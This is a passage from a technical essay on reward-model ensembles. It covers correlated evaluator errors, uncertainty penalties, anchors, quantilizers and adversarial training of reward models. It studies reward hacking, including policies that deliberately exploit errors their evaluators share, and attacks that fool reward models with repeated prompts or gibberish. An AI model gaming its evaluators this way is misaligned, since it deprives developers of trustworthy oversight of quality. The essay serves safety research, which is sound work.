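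Chen's better estimate comes from 67 models and 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4) the 2.1% predicted from the correct correlation. Fitting a separate correlation for every pair raised the prediction only to 2.3%. These figures rest on 17 problems that no model solved. The gap grows with the number of models, from no gap for a pair to 2.5 times for all 67, so it is probably much smaller for a typical five-member ensemble.

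Question format also mattered. Chen found that at least one model correctly answered each of 130 difficult multiple-choice science questions. With the options removed, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 questions from that set. A large pool will usually contain some model that guesses the right option, so multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures that appear in open-ended answers. However, five language models graded the open-ended answers, and their shared errors could have affected the count.

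### A larger share of a smaller error

Better evaluators also make fewer mistakes. If two evaluators each have accuracy a and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

(1 − a)² + ρa(1 − a)

If two models each have accuracy a = 0.6 and their errors have correlation ρ = 0.3, both are wrong 23% of the time. With a = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, both are wrong 6% of the time. Joint mistakes are less than a third as common in the second case, even though the correlation is twice as high.

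The same can happen to a five-member ensemble's scores. In this made-up case, improving the members cuts the total variance of each one's error to a quarter but doubles the shared fraction:

| | Weaker members | Better members |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one member's error | 1 | 0.25 |
| Shared fraction ρ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Variance of the shared error | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.48 | 0.04 |
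| Variance of the mean's error | 0.52 | 0.21 |

The better ensemble is preferable because the variance of its mean's error has fallen by more than half. But expected disagreement has fallen to a twelfth of its earlier value, so a variance penalty of the same strength now has almost no effect. A developer who used disagreement to measure the remaining error would greatly overestimate how much the members had improved.

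Growing overlap can offset improvement only up to a point. Because ρ cannot exceed 1, the shared variance cannot exceed the total. If the shared fraction starts at 0.4, then once the total variance falls below 40% of its original value, the shared variance must be lower than it was at the start, however alike the members have become.

Kohli's results across tasks show a similar pattern. The shortfall is how far the panel's accuracy fell below what Kohli's simulation predicted for independent judges. In the last task, RewardBench, judges choose the better of two responses, the same kind of comparison used in preference training.

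| Task | Panel accuracy | Effective votes | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication, main set | 72.0% | 2.18 | 22.0 |
| Implication, another set | 77.7% | 2.35 | 14.0 |
| Choosing the better explanation | 88.7% | 2.48 | 7.6 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 1.99 | 6.8 |

The panel was worth about two independent votes on every task, but it lost less accuracy to the missing votes on tasks where the judges were more accurate. These rows compare easier and harder tasks for the same judges, so they illustrate the reply but don't show what happens as judges improve. On RewardBench, the panel was wrong on 7.3% of the items, while independent judges would have been wrong on only 0.5%, so correlation accounted for nearly all of the remaining error.

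*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared a weaker and a stronger evaluator as the source of reward. Both checked responses to medical and science questions against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. A credit counted as incorrect if three frontier models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all rejected it. Training against the weaker evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, produced about seven times as many incorrect credits as training against the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly identical. Both evaluators accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the response never stated, and accepted a related topic in place of the required one. The two might therefore have shared many errors if combined in an ensemble, even though the stronger evaluator made far fewer.

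Capability does not remove errors that come from the target. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger evaluator, judges that used the rubrics preferred it to the original model, while judges without rubrics preferred the original. Its answers had become more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Most of the rubrics' criteria rewarded answers for including something, so an evaluator that applied the same rubrics more accurately would still reward the same long answers. Reward models trained on biased labels have the same problem.

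### Errors on the outputs that a policy can reach

An ensemble can also have a lower average error but a worse tail. Suppose one ensemble overrates 10% of responses by 5 points, and a better one overrates only 0.1% of them by 10 points, with all members making the same error in each case. The variance of the shared error falls from 2.25 to 0.10, so the second ensemble would look much better on an ordinary test. But a search over 10,000 responses would still include about ten that it overrates, and would probably select one of them if the rest differed in quality by only a few points. The selected response would then be overrated by 10 points instead of 5. The outcome of the search depends on the size and tail of c on the outputs that the policy can reach.

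Most studies of overlap used fixed sets of questions, and none of the overlap rates from Kim, Goel, Kohli or Chen describe answers from a policy optimized against the evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, notes that a reward model that predicts well on its training distribution may not predict well on the optimized policy's responses. In an ensemble, the correlation between errors could also rise, because the policy concentrates on errors its evaluators share, or fall, because the members extrapolate differently.

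*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) provides limited evidence from optimized answers. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, with a single language-model judge as the reward in each run. The judges did not see the correct answers. Wang then gave the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges to a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters, and measured the rise in its acceptance rate as a fraction of the largest possible rise. For answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge, the result was 0.05 with one policy and −0.18 with the other, so the exploits hardly transferred. For answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges, the result was higher, between 0.07 and 0.36.

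One would expect this if better judges miss only the errors that are hard for any judge to notice. In one typical case, the largest Qwen judge accepted a solution whose every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. But the comparison involved only one Llama judge, and some of the answers counted as fooling the largest Qwen judge were correct and had been misread by the automatic grading.

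### Whether stronger policies find more

Early evidence on the effect of policy strength was mixed. Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its learned and gold scores was almost the same, although they had expected it to overoptimize faster. They obtained similar results with a much larger reward model. The comparison covered only two policy sizes, both small by current standards.

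Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases in which more capable agents did worse. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, including traffic control and epidemic response, and varied the agents' size, length of training, precision of control over actions and quality of observations. Optimizing five of the nine flawed rewards eventually lowered the true reward, and in four of these five cases the agents' behaviour changed suddenly at some level of capability.

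In one task, the true goal was short journeys but the reward measured average speed. Smaller policies let a car merge onto a motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the average speed high but left its passengers stuck. Five reward models that had all learned to value average speed would all have rated the second strategy highly. A developer who tested the reward models only with smaller policies would have had no warning, because those policies never stopped the car. However, the rewards in these tasks were formulas written by people rather than learned. Greater capability also did not always hurt, since larger agents in an Atari game scored better on both the flawed reward and the true one.

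Recent experiments with language models have mostly found that the evaluator matters more than the size of the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weaker evaluator. At each size, about 39% of newly earned credits were incorrect at the start of training, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. With the stronger evaluator and the smallest policy, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. These estimates are conservative because the researchers counted a credit as false only if all three frontier models rejected it.

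Wang's results for policy size were mixed. Against the largest Qwen judge, the larger policy took fewer than half as many training steps to raise acceptance of wrong answers by half of the possible amount. At a lower threshold of 30%, the difference disappeared, and against the middle-sized Qwen judge the larger policy was slower. The judge had a clearer effect. With the smaller policy, training raised the acceptance of wrong answers as follows:

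| Qwen judge | Before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| 3 billion parameters | 27% | 86% |
| 7 billion parameters | 16% | 47% |

Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Size alone did not explain how deeply judges were fooled, since judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families differed widely. Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of the gap in ability between judge and policy, and only one judge was smaller than the policy it scored.

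*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models exploited their reward less. With a reward that took the answer's content into account, the rate of reward hacking on safety questions about images fell from 25.5% at 2 billion parameters to 11.9% at 32 billion. A reward based only on outcomes still produced poor results at the largest size. The paper concludes that scale and better rewards help each other but neither is enough alone.

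Wang and Mahmoud and colleagues used one evaluator at a time as the reward, so their results apply to ensembles only indirectly. They show that a larger policy doesn't necessarily exploit a fixed fault more. But an ensemble with an uncertainty penalty would block some exploits and leave others, and a larger policy might be better at finding the ones that remain.

The conflict may arise partly because a stronger policy also produces more good answers, which compete with the exploits. This effect appears in the earlier formula for the share of verifier-accepted answers that are wrong, where α is the chance that the policy is right and ε is the chance that a wrong answer passes.

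| Policy and task | α | ε | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker policy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Stronger policy, same task | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Stronger policy, harder task | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |

The stronger policy's wrong answers are five times as convincing, but on the same task fewer of them get through because it makes fewer errors. When developers give it harder work, where it is wrong as often as the weaker policy used to be, more wrong answers get through. An experiment that enlarges the policy but keeps the task fixed can miss this increase.

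### Policies that anticipate their evaluators

The policies that Lyu and colleagues trained had to find an exploit by chance hundreds of times before learning it. A policy that knew how its evaluators worked could instead reason about what they would accept and produce it deliberately. An exploit that random sampling would almost never find could then become common immediately.

Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture deliberate manipulation of a reward model, because they considered their models too weak for it. They warned that their scaling laws might break down once models became capable of it. Their models were of the GPT-3 generation, so their finding on policy size is weak evidence about policies that plan around an evaluator. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that closer scrutiny will become much less effective as policies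 develop situational awareness, meaning knowledge of their own circumstances, such as how people train and evaluate them.

There is reason to think such a policy would aim mainly at shared errors. Member-specific errors in an ordinary ensemble depend on accidents such as the random seed, which a policy cannot work out from general knowledge. Shared errors come from labelling habits, common training text and written guidelines, which it may know well. Its best prediction of any member's score is then close to q + c, leaving out u_j. If it privately drafts several answers and submits the one with the highest predicted score, it is already optimizing roughly q + c, which an uncertainty penalty does not change.

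That is not always harmful. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, selecting on q + c gives the same result as an ensemble with unlimited members, so shared error rises but so does true quality. It is harmful when c has extreme values that the policy can find by reasoning, or when the best way to raise c lowers q. The penalty also still helps somewhat against a policy that predicts the members' errors badly. If the policy predicts that all five members will overrate some kind of answer and only three do, the members' scores differ and the penalty lowers the reward.

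Deliberate exploitation also differs from an honest mistake that policy and evaluators share, because the policy must recognize an error that the evaluators miss. Goel and colleagues found that nine language-model judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a larger Llama model correct on 67%, although the Llama model had answered 51% of the multiple-choice versions correctly and the Qwen model 41%. A policy that resembles its evaluators can therefore receive undeserved reward without any understanding of them.

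When a policy is more accurate than its evaluators, their shared errors can also penalize its correct answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges underestimated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge whose own answer is wrong marks the right one as a mistake. Suppose all five ensemble members would give the same wrong answer to a question, and the policy can predict that answer as well as produce the right one. It gets a higher reward for the wrong answer, and since the members agree, the uncertainty penalty deducts nothing. More capable members would remove some of these cases, but only if they matched the policy on the questions where it was more accurate.

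## What information can expose a shared error

When all five members prefer the same wrong answer, their scores don't reveal the error, but a person who works through the problem could notice it at once. That person's judgment is an external anchor, meaning evidence about true quality that doesn't come from the members' scores. Developers who can't get enough of this evidence can distrust responses unlike the training data, add members with different origins, or train an attacker to look for failures. Each of these methods exposes a shared error only if an assumption about that error holds. Developers can also limit how hard they optimize, which reduces the damage from a shared error but doesn't expose it.

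### Verifiers and human labels

The most reliable way to expose a shared error is an exact verifier, a program that compares an answer with a known solution. In the earlier example, five members gave response B a mean score of 5 when its true quality was 0. A verifier that returns 0 reveals the error of 5, however closely the members agree. But verifiers exist for few tasks, and they miss errors in anything they don't check. For example, a mathematics verifier that checks only the final number will pass a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning.

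Human judgements cover more tasks but cost more, so it matters which responses people judge. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a shared error that makes it outscore every response without one. If people judge five ordinary responses, the chance that they see such a response is about 0.5%. If they instead judge the winners of five best-of-n searches with n = 1,000, the chance is over 99%, because each search has a 63% chance of containing such a response, and one always wins if present.

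Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, worked out where a limited number of expert labels does the most good. In their set-up, developers label some responses, use the labels to correct a language-model judge, and then optimize a policy against the corrected judge under a KL penalty of strength β. Compared with optimizing against the truth, the loss (in quality minus the KL penalty) is at most

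C · V / (2β)

Here V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error on the kind of response the experts labelled. C is the largest factor by which any response is more likely under the optimized policy, or a policy between it and the ideal one, than in the labelled sample. If the optimized policy produces some exploit 10% of the time and each labelled response has a 0.001% chance of being that exploit, C is at least 10,000. The corrected judge can then look accurate on the labelled responses and still be unsafe to optimize against.

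The researchers solve this by labelling responses drawn from what they call the envelope. To construct it, they take the highest probability each response would have under any policy optimized against a reward close to the current judge, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. They prove that labelling from this distribution minimizes the worst possible C. In practice, developers can draw responses from a policy optimized against the current judge and keep the rarer ones more often.

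A simplified case shows how many labels this can save. Suppose the original policy produces 100 different bad responses with a total probability of 0.1%, the judge overrates all of them, and each label corrects only the response it belongs to. Under the researchers' theorem, even with 71,000 labels on ordinary responses, there would be a 95% chance that strong optimization leaves a policy that gives bad responses more than a tenth of the time. About 1,500 labels from the envelope would be enough to correct all 100 with the same probability.

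In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with ordinary samples did not. The guarantee assumes that the truth is close to the current judge, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't verify this. It also treats the experts' labels as the truth. If the experts and the judge both favour confident answers, having the experts label more answers will not reveal the bias.

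Using disagreement to choose which responses people label is a poor way to find shared errors, because it directs people away from the responses on which the members agree. In a small pilot reported in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab also found no reliable training benefit from choosing prompts with high disagreement instead of random ones. Over three pairs of runs, it improved a held-out judge's score by 0.023 on average (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069). The ensemble itself supplied the preference labels, so the pilot added no outside evidence about quality.

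### Why one noisy anchor is not enough

Anchors make errors too. Let an anchor's score be q + η, where η is its error. Measuring member j against this anchor gives

r_j − (q + η) = c − η + u_j

The anchor's error, η, enters every member's measured error equally, so it looks exactly like an error the members share. If η is independent of the members' errors, the apparent variance of the shared error is Var(c) + Var(η), where c is the true shared error. Five perfect reward models would seem to share a fault if developers compared them with a noisy judge. The judge's error doesn't change how much the models disagree, so their disagreement can't reveal the mistake.

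A second anchor can remove this illusion. Subtract each anchor from the ensemble's mean score:

first difference = c + ū − η₁

second difference = c + ū − η₂

Now multiply the two differences and average the product over many responses. If the anchors' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the members' errors, every term containing η₁ or η₂ averages out, which leaves

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

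This is the true variance of the mean's error. The part due to member-specific errors, Var(u)/J, equals expected disagreement divided by J − 1. Subtracting that part leaves Var(c), which cannot be determined from the scores alone.

Afrin and Shihab checked the method on simulated errors for four members that shared half their error variance. The true variance of the mean's error was 0.625. The single-anchor estimate was 1.626 with an anchor whose own error had a variance of 1, while the two-anchor estimate was 0.623. Subtracting 0.125, a third of the expected disagreement (0.375), from the two-anchor estimate gives about 0.5, which matches the true shared variance.

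The method depends on the anchors' independence. If both anchors share the members' error, so that η₁ = η₂ = c, each difference reduces to ū and the shared error disappears from the estimate. If the anchors share an error only with each other, the estimate is too high. Afrin and Shihab therefore consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a held-out reward model.

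Two learned anchors, an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3 and a 7-billion-parameter one based on Mistral, did poorly when tested. On school mathematics problems, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42, and they ranked a correct answer first on 73% and 66% of the problems with at least one correct answer. On open-ended prompts, where developers most need a learned anchor, the correlation was −0.21. Two anchors that both tracked quality with independent errors would have a positive correlation, so this pair did not meet the conditions on those prompts. A verifier for programming problems did not help either, because every program the policy wrote failed its tests.

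Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the two-anchor estimate into a guarantee, or certificate, for best-of-n. They compared two candidate answers per problem, which removes any error that is constant for the problem, and added a margin to the estimated variance to allow for sampling error. With m pairs and the settings they used, the margin is

4 · √(ln 40 / (2m))

On mathematics problems, where one of the two anchors was exact, 80 pairs gave a margin of 0.61, while the median estimate was only 0.017. Across all 855 combinations of members, rules and search sizes, the resulting limit on the error was no tighter than the one the scoring scale already imposed, so the certificate was valid but uninformative. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

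Even a precise variance describes only the sampled responses. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million probability, 100,000 pairs of ordinary answers will probably contain no example of it.

### Distance from the training data

A measure of distance from the training data can flag an unfamiliar response even when the members agree about it. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, built one from a single reward model. The model turns each response into a list of numbers e, called an embedding, and its last layer multiplies these by learned weights to get the score. The uncertainty of the score is

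U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

M = aI + the sum of e eᵀ over the training responses

where I is the identity matrix, a is a positive constant and b sets the scale. The matrix M records how well the training data cover each direction in the space of embeddings. U is small in directions with many training examples and large in directions with few.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the training data contain 100 responses with embedding (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). With a = 1, M has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. A new response at (1, 0) gets U = 0.10b, and one at (0, 1) gets U = 0.71b. The second response is about seven times as uncertain, even if five separately trained models would all give it the same score.

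Zhang and colleagues tested the estimate with the gold-model method, using a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. During reinforcement learning, U rose as the gap between the learned and gold scores widened, for both dialogue and summaries. On summaries, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models didn't fix this.

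They then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the policies' answers with the help of GPT-4 and human labellers. A policy penalized by U was compared with one penalized by disagreement in the three-member ensemble. The U policy won 64% of comparisons and lost 26% on summaries, and won 39.5% and lost 31% on dialogue. Each ensemble member was less than half the size of the single reward model, so the advantage may come partly from better scores rather than better uncertainty estimates.

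Any such penalty also lowers the scores of good responses that are new, because an original proof can be as far from the training data as a page of nonsense. To reduce this problem, Zhang and colleagues measured the uncertainty of the policy's average embedding instead of penalizing each response separately. In the two-number example, responses at (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have U = 0.71b, but their average is (1, 0), with U = 0.10b. If the last layer's weight on the second number is wrong, the model overrates one response and underrates the other by the same amount, so the policy gains nothing on average from the error. A policy that always moves in the same unfamiliar direction still receives the full penalty.

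In comparisons on summaries, this version won 67% and lost 30% against the version that penalized each response. It also measured responses against reference answers, which explains part of the gain. The method with reference answers beat the same method without them by 74% to 17%.

The estimate covers only errors in the last layer's weights. The theorem behind it assumes an infinitely wide network and puts the rest of the error into a constant. If the embedding leaves out whatever makes an answer false, true and false answers are equally far from the training data. Biased labels are a bigger problem, because raising the number of training responses at (1, 0) from 100 to 10,000 lowers U there from 0.10b to 0.01b even if labellers overrated every response.

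Distance also doesn't show how large an error is. In the earlier example of overrated long summaries, U would grow in proportion to length, as disagreement did. U would stop the exploit only if b were large enough, and choosing b requires some idea of how wrong the reward model could be.

### Members with different origins

A new ensemble member can expose a shared error only if it does not have the fault that causes the error. A new random seed changes little that could cause a shared error. New labels, new training text or a new scoring method might change more.

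| Cause of the shared error | Member that could disagree | Why it might agree anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers reward confident answers | One trained on labels from experts who check the facts | The experts also trust a confident tone when they can't check |
| A quirk of one pretrained model | One built on another model family | Both families learned the quirk from similar text |
| Members read only the start of a response | One that reads the whole response | The mistake isn't visible in the text at all |
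| Members reward accuracy but not usefulness | One trained to judge usefulness | It also mistakes short, vague answers for useful ones |

Replacing some of the members turns a shared error into disagreement, but the penalty may still be too weak. Suppose a response triggers a fault worth 5 points in some of an ensemble's five members. The reward changes as follows:

| Members with the fault | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 1 × standard deviation |
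|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| 4 | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | +3 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Under the minimum rule, one member without the fault is enough to remove the incentive to exploit it. A penalty of one standard deviation removes the incentive only when fewer than half the members have the fault. If k of J members have it, the penalty coefficient κ must exceed √(k/(J − k)), which is 2 for four members out of five. An ordinary penalty may therefore not correct every error that a single independent reward model detects when it is added to an existing ensemble.

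The minimum rule has the opposite weakness, because one member's low score determines the result. If the scores are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, either four members overrate the response or one underrates it. The disagreement shows that there is an error but not which members made it. Adding a member that differs more from the others will produce more disagreement of both kinds, so the penalty will reject more good responses along with the bad ones. An anchor can show which members are right, at least on the responses it covers.

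Kohli, like Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensemble members' different origins help less than one might hope. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three families were worth about 1.5 independent members, while pairs of DeBERTa models were worth 1.1 to 1.2. That comparison changed both the number of members and their families, so it can't isolate the benefit of variety. The audit also used a single reward model as its anchor, and that model's own errors would have made the members look more alike than they were.

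### Limiting optimization without finding the error

Developers can also limit the damage from errors they cannot detect. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It ranks actions by expected value, then picks at random from the top fraction p of a base distribution instead of taking the best one. The base might be the actions a person would ordinarily take. For a language model, the natural base is the original policy. With p = 0.01, developers could draw 1,000 responses and choose at random among the ten highest-scoring.

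The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let π_init(y) be the original probability of response y and Q(y) its probability under the quantilizer. Responses outside the top fraction get probability zero, and those inside have their original probability divided by p. So for every response

Q(y) ≤ π_init(y) / p

Let k(y) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by k(y) and adding up over all responses gives

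expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost under the original policy) / p

With p = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the original policy. If the original policy causes a serious failure once in a million responses, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. This bound doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds however badly all the members misjudge the failure and however heavy the tail of their error.

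A limit on KL divergence gives no such protection. In the most extreme row of the earlier table on heavy tails, the chance of exceeding the threshold rose by a factor of ten trillion with almost no divergence. A quantilizer with p = 0.01 could raise that chance by a factor of at most 100.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It multiplies any expected harm by at most n, because it can select a response only if that response is among the n candidates. A quantilizer with p = 0.01 therefore has the same worst case as best-of-n with n = 100. If scores are normally distributed, however, the quantilizer's choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-n. This fits Taylor's result, which MIRI reports, that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same limit on expected harm.

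The drawback is lower quality whenever the scores would have been trustworthy. The table gives the average true quality of the chosen response in two earlier examples. In one, five ensemble members make normally distributed errors with a shared variance of 0.4. In the other, quality follows a standard normal distribution and one response in 1,000 has a shared error of 100.

| p | Expected cost rises to at most | Quality with normal errors | Quality with the rare error |
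|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 2.7 | 0 |

With normal errors, best-of-n with n = 10,000 reached 3.1, so p = 0.01 gives up about 0.9 points of quality for unnecessary protection. With the rare error, p = 0.01 is close to ideal because only a tenth of the top 1% have the error, but at p = 0.001 the overrated responses fill the whole selection. Choosing p well requires a rough idea of how common overrated responses are, which again doesn't come from the scores.

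According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilizing is the best choice if some fairly common actions are much better than simply imitating the base distribution. Otherwise, imitation is better in most of the cases analyzed.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If the original policy gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a factor of 100 allows the quantilizer to give it every time. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, perhaps partly because the factor compounds with each choice. Over ten separate choices with p = 0.01, a particular sequence of actions can become 100¹⁰ times as likely. To keep the factor at 100, developers would have to quantilize whole plans instead of single steps, but whole plans that are both ordinary and good are much harder to sample.

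### Attacking the reward model

Developers could instead go looking for the exploits before a policy finds them, and train the reward model to reject them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* did this with a policy that attacks one reward model while a second serves as a check. The attack has to score above the first model's average for ordinary responses. Among responses that do, the attacker earns

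r₁ − w · r₂

where r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the second model's score and w is a weight, which the researchers tuned between 8 and 12. A large w pushes the attacker towards responses that the second model considers bad.

Putting the decomposition into this formula shows what the attacker will miss:

r₁ − w · r₂ = u₁ − w · u₂ − (w − 1)(q + c)

A shared error lowers the attacker's reward, so training steers the attacker away from such errors. With w = 10, a worthless response that only the target overrates by 2 points earns the attacker 2, while one that both models overrate by 2 points earns −18. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* acknowledges in its limitations that the search may miss responses that every reward model wrongly rates highly.

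Within those limits, the method found failures in leading reward models of the time. Human judges confirmed that the attack fooled a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model in all sampled cases, a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model in 83% and a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model in 79%. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak, as one would expect from a search that selects for member-specific errors.

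The same study explains why disagreement can help find attacks even where it makes a poor penalty. The disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of only −0.05 with the gold score on ordinary responses, but −0.70 on the attacker's responses. The attacker had trained to make the two models differ as much as possible, so they disagreed far more on its responses than they would on a normal policy's.

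To repair the target, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary response marked as better than an attack, and trained a new reward model from scratch. The attack stopped working after two rounds. Policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined, although their best quality improved only slightly. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

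The attack's failure after two rounds doesn't rule out exploits that the two models share. To search for those, the attacker needs an anchor in place of the second reward model. If the attacker's reward is r̄ − q, the ensemble's mean score minus the true quality, it equals c + ū and now increases with the shared error c.

The paper describes two earlier proposals of this kind. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested searching for cases where a reward model and human annotators disagree. They did not implement the idea, and having people judge every attack would be expensive. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a verifier against an adversary on tasks such as school mathematics, where a program can check the answers. If the anchor is fallible, the attacker's reward is c + ū − η, so the attacker would also find good responses that the anchor underrates. Training the reward model to reject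 those responses would replace one error with another, so the choice of anchor matters as much here as it does for measuring the shared error.
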